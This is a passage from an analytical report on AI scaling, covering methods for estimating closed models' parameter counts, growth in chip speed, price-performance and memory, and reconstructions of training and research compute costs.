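The factor of two is Erdil's judgement, not a measured error, since he had no closed models of known size to test the method on. The estimate depends on a size for GPT-4 that OpenAI never published, and it assumes that GPT-4o has the same proportion of active parameters as GPT-4. This kind of estimate also goes out of date quickly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran at about 60 tokens per second in 2024, which was part of why Erdil guessed that it had 400 billion parameters. Kimi K3 runs at 62 tokens per second and has seven times as many parameters.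 Chips now have larger and faster memories and models are sparser, so a model with a much larger total parameter count can run at the same speed.

### Inferring size from memorised text

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) uses texts so widespread that nearly every developer's training data must contain them many times, such as the Bible, *Hamlet* and *Alice in Wonderland*. If all models were trained on the same text, differences in how well they can continue it should mostly reflect how much they can store.

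He took 37 such texts and four obscure recent ones as a baseline. From each he cut fragments of six lengths, from 4 to 24 tokens, at 100 random places, and asked the model for the next word in five different phrasings. The result for each model is a list of 444 accuracy scores. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, reduces the list to the single number z that best separates the models from one another, and a curve fitted to models of known size turns z into a parameter count in billions:

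$$\hat{N} = 41.18 \, e^{0.62 z}$$

The calibration set was 19 dense open-weight models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. Nikolić left each one out in turn, refitted the curve on the other 18 and predicted the missing size. Every prediction was within a factor of two. He also built a test that compares two models text by text to determine which is larger. About 90 percent of its positive results were correct.

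The estimate is unreliable for mixtures of experts, because only part of the model is used for each word. Nikolić gives lower bounds for these models instead. He takes the larger of half the curve's estimate and the size of the largest dense model that the pairwise test ranks below the target. For 16 open mixtures of experts, the bounds ranged from 11 to 86 percent of the true size. Kimi K2.5 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro each have about 1 trillion parameters, but their bounds were 405 billion and 111 billion.

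The curve can overestimate a mixture of experts, although Nikolić argues that it can't because each prediction uses only a subset of the model's parameters. In his own results, it puts WizardLM-2 8x22B at 302 billion parameters when the model has 176 billion, and the bound falls below the true count only because the estimate is halved. The bounds therefore rest on a pattern observed in 16 models, and some closed models could be exceptions.

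For closed models, the method gives lower bounds of 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6, 405 billion for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 111 billion for both GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. The 405 billion figure recurs because the pairwise test can't give a bound higher than the size of the largest dense model in the comparison. The bound for Claude Opus 4.6 would hold whether the model had 500 billion parameters or 5 trillion.

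### Inferring size from obscure facts

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a model's total parameter count from its recall of facts such as the founding year of a provincial museum. Although reasoning can often replace stored information, a model can't deduce facts like these and has to store them. Earlier experiments suggest that language models store about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a model that can recall more facts needs more parameters.

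Li, the chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, collected 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty. The first tier includes a question about the capital of Norway, and the seventh includes one about which body of water the Bolshaya Khopa, a river in Arkhangelsk Oblast, flows into. He sorted the questions into tiers using six reference models, from one with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each question belongs to the tier of the smallest reference model that answered it correctly, and the seventh tier holds the questions that none of them answered correctly. He dropped questions that a smaller reference model got right and a larger one got wrong.

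In the first version, from April 2026, a correct answer scored 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1. The accuracy A is the average over the tiers. Li fitted

$$A = \alpha \log_{10} N + \beta$$

to 89 open-weight models, with N in billions, and solved the equation for N to estimate the size of closed ones. The slope α was 0.147, so ten times the parameters gave 14.7 more percentage points. When he left out one model at a time, the typical error was a factor of 1.59, and 88 percent of the predictions were within a factor of 3. For mixtures of experts the total predicted accuracy better than the active count did, which makes sense if the facts are spread over all the experts.

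This calibration looks about as good as Nikolić's, and it covers mixtures of experts, but it is difficult to extrapolate beyond the models used to fit it. With a slope of 0.147, one percentage point of accuracy changes the estimated size by 17 percent, and ten points change it almost fivefold. GPT-5.5 scored 71.9 percent, which gave an estimate of 9.7 trillion parameters with a 90 percent interval of 3.2 to 28.7 trillion. The only open-weight models in the calibration near or above a trillion parameters were Kimi K2.5 and its successor, at about 1 trillion, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 1.6 trillion.

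The three methods can give very different results, as they do for GPT-4o. Nikolić's bound is 111 billion parameters, Erdil's estimate is 200 billion, and Li's first version gave 720 billion, with an interval of 241 billion to 2.1 trillion. For GPT-4, the same version gave 666 billion, a little over a third of the reported 1.8 trillion.

### The dispute over GPT-5.5

The figure of 9.7 trillion spread widely online, and two outside researchers, whom Li thanks in the revised paper, reran his code. They found that it set negative tier scores to zero, although Li had written that a model could score below zero on a tier if it gave many wrong answers.

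Small models tend to answer hard questions confidently and wrongly, so under the stated rule they lose points on the upper tiers. The floor cancels these losses and raises the small models' scores, but it hardly changes the scores of the largest models, which make fewer such errors. This makes the fitted line flatter, so it reaches GPT-5.5's score at a much higher parameter count.

The two researchers also found that around 9 percent of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, mostly because several people or places share a name. When they removed the floor and those questions, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with an interval of 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. They didn't claim this was its real size. They took the sixfold drop as a sign that the method depends too much on scoring choices, but still thought the idea behind it was sound.

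I'd be wrong to call 1.5 trillion the corrected value, in any case.

Removing the floor makes the line fit the models of known size less well. In Li's revised data, R² (the share of the variation in scores that the line accounts for) drops from 0.93 to 0.83. But a better fit to these models doesn't necessarily mean a better estimate for GPT-5.5, because nearly all of them are far smaller than it is likely to be, and scoring rules that fit them equally well can give different estimates for larger models.

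In Li's revision, wrong answers score zero, the same as refusals, so no tier's score can go negative and a floor at zero has no effect. He also cleaned the questions and fitted the line to 93 open-weight models instead of 89. The revised estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

| Version | Score for a wrong answer | Floor at zero | GPT-5.5 | 90% interval |
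|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | −1 | yes | 9.7 trillion | 3.2–28.7 trillion |
| Outside check | −1 | no | 1.5 trillion | 0.26–8.3 trillion |
| Revised version | 0 | no effect | 4.7 trillion | 1.5–15.1 trillion |
| Revised data, old penalty | −1 | yes | 4.9 trillion | 1.8–13.1 trillion |
| Revised data, old penalty | −1 | no | 1.5 trillion | 0.28–8.0 trillion |

The last two rows show the effect of each problem separately. With the old penalty and the floor still in place, the revised data give about half the original estimate. Removing the floor then reduces that result to less than a third of its value.

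Scoring without a penalty is also biased, because it favours models that guess. Claude Opus 4.7 often declines to answer when it is unsure, and its estimated size fell from 4.0 trillion parameters to 538 billion under this scoring. With a penalty of −2, the estimate would be 1.5 trillion. Li therefore treats the estimates for such models as lower bounds. He also withdrew the claim that almost no model can answer anything in the seventh tier, because that result came from the old scoring. The best models get 25 to 28 percent of that tier's questions right.

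Individual models can still be far off the line. It underestimates the size of one variant of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the largest model in the calibration, by a factor of about ten. Kimi K3 would be a useful test because its size is public and it is much larger than any model Li used to fit the line.

### How fast parameter counts are growing

The research firm Omdia estimates that parameter counts have grown about 5 percent a year since 2021, or 28 percent over five years. This is hard to reconcile with the growth of the largest open model from 1 trillion to 2.8 trillion parameters in a single year, but growth rates depend heavily on the starting point and on which parameters are counted.

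| From | To | Parameters counted | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | total | 57% |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | active | −8% |
| PaLM, April 2022 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | total | 47% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | total | 14% |
| Switch Transformer, January 2021 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | total | 11% |

Google's Switch Transformer, an early mixture of experts, had 1.6 trillion parameters in January 2021. Growth since then has been slow, and there was none up to DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Growth since GPT-3 has been more than 50% a year. The number of active parameters has declined, however, since Kimi K3 uses fewer for each token than GPT-3 did. Average growth across all new models would probably be slower than growth among the largest ones, because developers release many small models alongside each big one.

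A growth rate of 5 percent is therefore plausible for some samples, but it doesn't describe the largest models by total parameters since GPT-3. It also doesn't imply that growth in training compute has slowed, because compute depends on active parameters and training tokens.

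## Chip specifications and sales, and the gap they leave

AI chips have become 36 to 62 percent faster each year, depending on how researchers measure the improvement. Energy efficiency has grown by about 40 percent a year and price-performance by about 50 percent. Memory has improved more slowly. Training compute has grown much faster than all of these, increasing fivefold each year.

### Speed per chip and per watt

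Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that the speed of AI chips in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training, grew 36 percent a year. The estimate uses a database that Epoch AI compiles from manufacturers' datasheets, so it describes peak speeds. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found a doubling every 1.43 years, or 62 percent growth a year.

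Much of the difference probably comes from tensor cores, which Nvidia introduced in 2017. An ordinary core does one multiply-and-add step per clock cycle, while the first tensor cores did 64 by multiplying whole blocks of numbers at once. Rahman treats tensor cores as an improvement on top of the 36 percent. Del Sozzo and colleagues count them in the same series as ordinary cores, and they look only at Nvidia's datacentre chips because most AI work runs on those. Their figure is probably a better description of the chips developers train on, but it's a poor forecast because the switch to tensor cores happened only once.

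Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that the energy efficiency of leading chips doubles about every two years. In 16-bit arithmetic, Nvidia's H100 reached 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s per watt and Meta's MTIA reached 2.1 × 10¹². Chips in general may have improved more slowly. Epoch AI cites an analysis by Sun and colleagues of over 4,000 graphics chips, in which speed per watt doubled every three to four years.

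The H100 and H200 belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation. Blackwell (the B200, GB200, B300 and GB300) came next, followed by Vera Rubin. Nvidia advertises inference throughput per megawatt for these newer systems. It claims that the GB300 delivers up to 15 times the H200's throughput per megawatt when running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and up to 80 times with Kimi K3.

Memory probably explains part of the difference between 15 and 80. Even at four bits each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1,400 gigabytes, more than the 1,128 gigabytes on the comparison system's eight H200s. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would need only 800 gigabytes. Either model fits easily on a GB300 system, which links 72 chips.

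Nvidia also claims that Vera Rubin delivers up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt when each user gets 160 tokens per second. The GB300 can probably serve very few users at that speed, which would make the ratio large. All these figures are the manufacturer's best cases for whole systems, so they can't be used to extend the 40 percent trend, which is based on the rated speed and power of single chips.

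### What a dollar of chips buys

The estimate of 49 percent a year for price-performance comes from a study that Epoch AI published in August 2026. It covers 24 kinds of chip sold between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025. For each quarter Q, Epoch AI divided the combined performance of all the chips sold by the money spent on them:

$$\frac{\text{performance}}{\text{dollar}}(Q) = \frac{\sum_i P_i \, u_i(Q)}{\sum_i p_i \, u_i(Q)}$$

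P_i is the performance of chip i, p_i is its price in constant 2025 dollars, and u_i(Q) is the number sold in quarter Q. Each chip is weighted by the total amount buyers spent on it, so a high-performance chip that hardly anyone bought has little effect.

Performance here means peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A chip that does 8-bit operations twice as fast as another does 16-bit operations gets the same score, so switching to shorter numbers alone doesn't count as progress. However, if a manufacturer speeds up only 4-bit arithmetic, the score can rise even though training in 8 or 16 bits gets no faster.

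The quarterly averages below follow from Epoch AI's figures for each chip.

| Quarter | Spending (2025 dollars) | Blackwell's share of spending | Performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | $3.8 billion | 0% | 0.92 |
| Q2 2024 | $26.9 billion | 0% | 0.98 |
| Q4 2024 | $38.5 billion | 20% | 1.29 |
| Q2 2025 | $42.9 billion | 60% | 1.96 |
| Q4 2025 | $60.1 billion | 79% | 2.32 |

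Price-performance grew 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell. A line fitted to all 12 quarters gives 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. Without adjusting for inflation, the fitted rate would be 45 percent.

Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold from the first quarter to the last, or 40 percent a year. The fitted rate is higher because the averages stay flat for over a year and then climb quickly. Its interval comes from resampling the 12 quarters, which contain a single change of generation, so we can't use it to predict how large the next one will be. In the last quarter of 2025, when most buyers had already switched, the average rose by only 2.5 percent.

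A comparison over nine years gives some support to the 49 percent figure. In constant dollars, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did at its launch in 2016 and performs about 200 times as well. That makes it about 37 times as cost-effective, a gain of 49 percent a year.

Epoch AI's older estimates show slower growth. For 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021, it found a doubling every 2.46 years (33 percent a year), or every 2.07 years for the chips that machine learning researchers used. The team considered a doubling time of under two years implausible. The new estimate is 1.7 years, but progress has not necessarily sped up, because the older study gave every chip model the same weight regardless of sales and measured mainly 32-bit speed. A later Epoch AI estimate of 35 percent a year, with an interval of 25 to 47 percent, overlaps with the new one.

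### What the prices and peak ratings hide

Google and Amazon design chips mostly for their own use, so Epoch AI prices those chips at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners. It prices Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's profit. By this measure, Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but an outside customer couldn't have bought it at that price. This difference in pricing probably has a modest effect on the trend. The TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 made up 5 percent of spending in the last quarter of 2025, and leaving them out lowers that quarter's average by 6 percent.

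Most of the money went to Nvidia, so its profit margin matters more. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs around $6,400 to produce. That is about a quarter of the $26,000 that its price study assumes buyers paid for an H100, an older chip, in 2025. Nvidia could therefore raise price-performance a lot without any technical progress by accepting less profit, and stronger competition might force it to. The price study uses one representative price per chip and leaves out bulk discounts and the cost of the servers, networks and buildings that the chips need.

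Peak ratings can mislead in both directions. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists a November 2026 finding that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while peak 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The Russian press report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) explains the index behind the 4.6-fold figure. Epoch AI models how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens of earlier text in memory and adds about 1,000 new ones. The result depends on memory and the links between chips as well as on arithmetic. By this index, a GB300 does the work of eight H200s, and Vera Rubin does about 2.2 times the work of a GB300.

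The index is still calculated from specifications and ignores how mature the software is. When Epoch AI checked it with Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half the predicted throughput.

Measured performance can also be far higher than the specifications predict. In SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*, the GB300 has 1.5 times the four-bit speed of the GB200 and costs 1.2 times as much per hour to own, so it should do at most 1.25 times as much work per dollar. Its measured advantage with DeepSeek-V4-Pro peaked at 2.31 times. SemiAnalysis attributes this to the GB300's larger memory, which allows more efficient ways of splitting the model across chips.

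All these comparisons are about inference. Training depends less on memory speed because it processes many tokens at once, so peak ratings are probably a better guide to training than to inference, if multiplied by utilisation.

### Which gains can happen again

Rahman attributes the growth in speed to rising transistor counts, other manufacturing improvements and designs specialised for AI, with additional gains from tensor cores and shorter number formats. These sources differ greatly in how much more growth they are likely to provide.

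Gains from shorter number formats are the easiest to exhaust. A 16-bit number takes half the memory of a 32-bit one, and the circuits that multiply it take up less of the chip. Chips have gone from 32-bit numbers to 16, 8 and now 4 bits, and only two more halvings are possible before a number has a single bit. Del Sozzo and colleagues think it implausible that such gains could continue. They criticise Huang's law for comparing 16-bit speeds on old chips with 4-bit speeds on new ones, which gives nearly double the rate of progress they find.

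Shorter numbers may make models too inaccurate before chipmakers run out of shorter formats to offer. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that four-bit numbers work for inference with little loss of accuracy, but that going lower is hard. Training needs more precision because it adds up many small corrections, which shorter numbers can round away. At the time, mixing 8-bit and 16-bit numbers in training was a promising recent development.

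The jump from ordinary cores to tensor cores won't happen again either. A similar jump would need a new kind of circuit that suits neural networks even better. Designers have kept enlarging the blocks that tensor cores multiply, which helps because the chip can use each number more often after fetching it. Nvidia has also added support for skipping zeros. This can save a lot of work, but only if at least two numbers in every group of four are zero, and a model has to be adapted to fit that pattern.

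Larger chips increase speed per chip more than speed per dollar. The equipment that prints circuits onto silicon can expose only a limited area at a time, and Nvidia's chips had come close to that limit. With Blackwell, Nvidia began joining separate pieces of silicon, called dies, into one chip. Designers can add more dies, but a chip with four needs about twice the silicon and power of a chip with two. Smaller dies have fewer defects, which saves some money.

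That leaves smaller transistors, the one gain that manufacturers have repeated for decades and can keep repeating as long as they find ways to shrink them further. Since the end of Dennard scaling, though, each step has saved less power than it used to. If nothing replaces the gains from tensor cores and shorter formats, speed per chip will probably grow more slowly in the next decade than in the last one. Designers have found replacements before, so a slowdown is far from certain.

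### The memory wall

Gholami and colleagues compared how fast server hardware can calculate with how fast it can move data, over about 20 years.

| | Growth every two years | Growth per year | Growth over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak computing speed | 3.0× | 1.73× | 60,000× |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6× | 1.26× | 100× |
| Bandwidth between chips | 1.4× | 1.18× | 30× |

The name "memory wall" comes from a 1995 argument by William Wulf and Sally McKee. Suppose a processor finds 80 percent of its data in a small, fast memory nearby and fetches the other 20 percent from main memory. If each fetch takes more than five clock cycles, fetching takes more than one cycle per operation on average, so the processor has to wait for data and faster arithmetic doesn't help.

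More recent data show the same pattern. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory size and bandwidth in Nvidia's datacentre chips doubled every 3.3 to 3.4 years, a growth rate of about 23 percent a year.

The effect on language models is easiest to see in inference. According to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, a B200 can do 9,000 trillion four-bit operations and read 8 trillion bytes per second, or 1,125 operations for every byte. To write one token, a model needs two operations per active parameter. At four bits per parameter, a byte holds two parameters, so the chip does only four operations for each byte it reads. If it served a single user, its calculating units would be busy less than 0.4 percent of the time. With about 280 users at once, calculating would take as long as reading, because the chip can read each parameter once and use it for all of them. This estimate ignores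 the stored text of each conversation, which the chip also has to read. A mixture of experts needs even more users because their tokens go to different experts.

Gholami and colleagues saw this effect when they ran small models on an ordinary processor. GPT-2, which generates one token at a time, took much longer than BERT-Base, which processes a whole text at once, although both have nearly the same design and need about the same number of operations.

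In training, the model processes many known tokens together, so the chip does much more computation for each parameter it reads. Developers have so far worked around the memory wall here. If it had seriously held training back, utilisation should have fallen as chips got faster. Epoch AI found that utilisation rose slightly, by a factor of 1.1 a year (interval 1.0 to 1.2), though it had data for only 22 models.

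Gholami and colleagues found that the parameter counts of large language models grew 410-fold every two years, while the memory of a single chip only doubled. The much-quoted 410-fold figure describes 2018 to 2022 and is out of date. From GPT-3 to Kimi K3, total parameters grew about 2.5-fold every two years, which is much closer to the growth in memory.

Memory has also become the most expensive part of an AI chip. The chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies right next to the processor. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52 percent of component costs in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025, for chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. The processor dies stayed at 13 or 14 percent. If the errors in the cost estimates all pushed memory's share the same way, it could have been as low as 42 percent or as high as 62 percent in early 2024, and between 54 and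 73 percent in late 2025. These ranges overlap, but an error in the estimated price of memory would probably affect both dates in the same way, so the rise is more certain than either share.

Part of the rise comes from newer chips carrying more memory. The B300 has 288 gigabytes, more than double the H200's 141, according to Epoch AI. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, found that the price of HBM per gigabyte also rose by 35 percent between 2023 and 2025, because taller stacks of denser dies are harder to make. The price of ordinary memory fell by almost half between 2022 and 2025. They also note that memory dies used to quadruple in capacity every three to six years, while the latest quadrupling will take more than ten.

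According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), HBM can connect to the processor only through advanced packaging, and shortages of packaging capacity and HBM have repeatedly limited chip production.

All this could slow gains in price-performance in 2026, a year that Epoch AI's series doesn't reach. Ma and Patterson report that the prices of all kinds of memory surged that year. CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* says that in June 2026 American carmakers, retailers and other industries asked the government to deal with emerging shortages, which they blamed on demand from AI data centres. Nvidia could absorb higher memory costs, but it doesn't have to while demand exceeds supply.

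### How much spending has to supply

If training compute grows 5 times a year and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing speed, spending has to supply the rest:

$$\frac{5}{1.49} \approx 3.4$$

This is close to Epoch AI's figure of 3.5 times a year for the growth in training costs. Spending here means the cost of the chips for the time a run uses them, so it rises with the number of chips and the length of the run. Higher utilisation would slightly reduce the amount needed.

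Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals for annual growth are 4 to 6 times for training compute and 1.36 to 1.66 times for price-performance. If the errors are independent, spending probably has to grow by a factor of between 2.6 and 4.1 a year to fill the gap.

To find how much of the growth cheaper computing covers, it's best to compare logarithms, since the factors multiply:

$$\frac{\ln 1.49}{\ln 5} \approx 0.25$$

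Better price-performance therefore accounts for about a quarter of the growth, and higher spending for the other three quarters. Using the extremes of both intervals, the price-performance share ranges from 17 to 37 percent, so spending has the larger share even then. Epoch AI likewise attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to higher spending.

Over five years, training compute would grow about 3,100-fold and price-performance only 7-fold, so spending on the largest run would have to grow about 430-fold.

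However, the compute trend starts in 2020, while the price series runs from 2023 to 2025. If price-performance improves by a factor of 1.35 a year, as Epoch AI estimated earlier, spending has to grow by a factor of 3.7 a year instead of 3.4. Price-performance also improved unevenly. When it was nearly flat, spending had to grow by a factor of about 4.7 a year, compared with only about 2.5 during the switch to Blackwell. Even these figures are rough, because developers train on chips they bought earlier and the study counts chips when they are sold.

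Compute for the largest training runs has also grown faster than the supply of new chips. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing speed of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Training compute can grow faster than chip supply if runs get longer or the largest run uses a bigger share of the chips.

### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Epoch AI has also split the growth in training compute into physical quantities instead of money. It fitted separate trends to the number of chips, the length of the training run and the speed of each chip, using models that ranked among the ten largest at any time since 2018.

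| Source of growth | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 27% |

The shares again compare logarithms. Multiplying the three growth rates gives 3.6 times a year, less than the 4.2 that Epoch AI measured directly for training compute in this sample. The two figures differ because developers don't publish all three quantities for every model, so each trend comes from a slightly different set of models. For models with all three, the product grew 4.3 times a year, close to the direct estimate.

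The split depends somewhat on the sample. If the sample is the five largest models instead of the ten largest, the number of chips accounts for 48 percent of the growth. Starting in 2017 instead of 2018 raises the growth in chip speed from 1.4 to 1.6 times a year. Run length has grown a little more slowly in recent years. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown 1.4 times a year for language models since 2020, with an interval of 1.3 to 1.5.

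Faster chips account for about as much of the growth as better price-performance does, but developers paid for part of that 27 percent through higher chip prices. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the release prices of Nvidia's datacentre chips doubled about every five years.

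## Cost reconstructions, ownership records and surveys of access

Developers have met most of the growth in training compute by spending more, but they rarely publish what a training run cost. Researchers reconstruct the cost from the chips used and the training time, and their estimates depend heavily on which costs they include. The hardware for GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, but *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of the final training run at $40 million.

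### From chip-hours to dollars

The two figures are so far apart because the chips are still useful when the run ends. Cottier and colleagues charge the run only for the value the chips lose while it lasts. They assume that this value falls as fast as the price-performance of new chips improves, which they take to be r = 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of 1.38. A chip is then worth 72 percent of its price after a year. The hardware cost of a run is approximately

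$$P \times 10^{-rt} \times \frac{H}{8760} \times r \ln 10$$

P is the purchase price per chip, including a share of the surrounding equipment, t is the number of years between the chip's release and the start of the run, and H is the number of chip-hours. The constant 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and r ln 10 is the fraction of its current value that a chip loses per year of use, which is 0.32. When Cottier and colleagues know only the price of a single chip, they multiply it by about 1.64 for the rest of the server and by 1.23 for the network between servers.

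The cost estimates for GPT-4 can be checked against leaked figures of 25,000 A100 chips and a training run of 90 to 100 days. With that many chips, the $800 million hardware cost comes to $32,000 per chip. If the run began two years after the A100 came out, each chip was worth about $16,800 by then and lost about $1,400 in value during training. The loss across all the chips is $35 million, and electricity can plausibly account for the rest of the $40 million training cost.

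To estimate the cost of electricity, the team multiplies the chip-hours by the hardware's rated power, the share of that power it actually draws, the price per kilowatt-hour and an overhead for cooling and power conversion. On average across the frontier models, chips make up 44 percent of the cost, other server components 29 percent, the network 17 percent and energy 9 percent.

A simpler method multiplies the chip-hours by what a cloud company charges per hour, which gives costs about twice as high on average. In the GPT-4 example, depreciation comes to about 62 cents per chip-hour, while a rental price also covers the provider's buildings, idle hours and profit. Cottier and colleagues think rental prices overstate the cost for most frontier developers, who own their chips or have private deals.

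Under the depreciation method, faster chip improvement raises the calculated cost of training, because existing chips lose value faster. Replacing the older estimate of improvement, a factor of 1.38 a year, with the newer one of 1.49 raises the calculated cost of the same run on brand-new chips by 24 percent, although the developer paid nothing extra.

Neither method includes the cost of staff. For four models (GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B), the team used the lists of contributors to guess how much of their time each person had spent on the model, and assumed a median compensation of $330,000 a year. It also multiplied the compute of the final run by 1.2 to 4 to allow for experiments and failed attempts. On these assumptions, staff made up 29 to 49 percent of the cost of development, hardware 47 to 64 percent and energy 2 to 6 percent. The staff share is the least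 certain of these estimates. Gemini Ultra has 941 listed contributors, and the team assumed that 428 of them had typically worked on it for about 1 percent of their time.

### Why one estimate is 2.4 times a year and another 3.5

Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of training frontier models, defined as those among the ten largest by compute when released, had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. Epoch AI now puts the factor at 3.5.

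| Estimate | Models | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depreciation and energy | 41 | 2.4× | 2.0–2.9× |
| The same, without models trained on Google's TPUs | 22 | 3.0× | 2.4–3.7× |
| Cloud rental | 36 | 2.5× | 2.1–3.1× |
| Purchase price of the training hardware | 40 | 2.5× | 2.1–3.0× |
| Epoch AI, November 2026 | not given | 3.5× | not given |

Epoch AI doesn't break down its figure, so the reasons for the difference must partly be inferred. Google's chips probably explain a good part of it. Google doesn't sell its TPUs, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate a price. For the TPU v4 they calculated $2,203 from manufacturing costs and $12,119 from comparable chips on the market, and settled on about $5,200. Leaving out the models trained on TPUs raises growth to 3.0 times a year. One would expect the same rate if training compute grows 4.2 times a year, as it has for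 the largest models of all kinds since 2018, and price-performance improves 1.38 times a year.

The remaining difference probably comes from the choice of models. Cottier and colleagues included vision and game-playing systems and stopped at the end of 2023. Epoch AI's newer figure accompanies its trend for language models since 2020, and compute for those models has grown faster.

Epoch AI also still publishes the growth rate of 2.4 times a year, for large models of all kinds, next to a list of costs that runs to 2025. In 2023 dollars, the list puts GPT-3 at $2 million, GPT-4 at $40 million and Grok 4 at $500 million. Costs grew by a factor of about 3 a year both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to Grok 4. Epoch AI rounds these costs to one digit, and the cost of Grok 4 is as uncertain as its compute.

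Cottier and colleagues expected the largest publicly announced run to cost a billion dollars by the start of 2027. If costs had grown at either rate from the cost of Grok 4 in July 2025, they would have passed a billion dollars by the spring of 2026, but no public estimate confirms that they did.

### What else research budgets pay for

The final training run is also a small part of what developers spend on computing for research and development. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose this spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared it with the estimated cost of the models each company released. Final runs accounted for 22.6 percent of the spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. An earlier estimate for OpenAI in 2024 was 9.6 percent, or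 roughly $500 million out of $5 billion. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and models that were never released.

Only the totals for the two Chinese companies come from audited documents. To price the final runs, Denain and Wu converted FLOP into chip-hours and assumed a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per hour. The MiniMax result depends heavily on the video model Hailuo 02, which may have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 percent, with an interval of 6.4 to 23.5 percent. Z.ai's total covers only what it paid outside companies for computing, so its true share is probably lower than 12.3 percent.

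These shares all measure spending. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so final runs account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending.

If the shares are about right, research computing costs 4 to 10 times as much as the final runs. Cottier and colleagues assumed a factor of 1.2 to 4, but their factor covers the compute behind a particular model rather than a company's whole research programme.

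Epoch AI has also put together broader accounts for three companies, in millions of dollars.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Computing for research | 4,100 (42%) | 142 (45%) | 183 (59%) |
| Computing for inference | 2,700 (28%) | 38 (12%) | 9 (3%) |
| Staff | 2,900 (30%), including other costs | 48 (15%) | 72 (23%) |
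| Other | included above | 86 (27%) | 48 (15%) |

The figures for Anthropic are much less certain because they come from press reports of its own projections. The figures for MiniMax conflict, since Epoch AI's table gives $142 million for nine months, while Denain and Wu give $141 million for the twelve months that include those nine. If the table is right, the share of final runs at MiniMax is lower than 22.6 percent.

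Access depends partly on whether a newcomer also has to pay for all these experiments. A company behind the frontier can read papers, study finished models or train on their output, so it should be able to skip many dead ends. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea but Z.ai's doesn't, and Denain and Wu don't think three companies are enough to settle the question. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that such borrowing probably can't make up for a tenfold difference in compute. Even a company that knew immediately how a rival's model worked would need perhaps three months to train its own, and the rival would keep making progress during that time.

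According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

### Who owns the largest machines

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected public data on about 500 systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025, and on 225 older ones. They counted a system if it stood on a single campus, used AI chips and had at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading system at the time. They calculated growth rates from the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating.

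| | Growth per year | 90% interval | Summit, January 2019 | Colossus, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing speed, 16-bit | 2.5× | 2.4–2.7× | | over 50 times Summit |
| Number of chips | 1.6× | 1.5–1.8× | 27,648 | 200,000 |
| Speed per chip | 1.6× | 1.5–1.7× | | |
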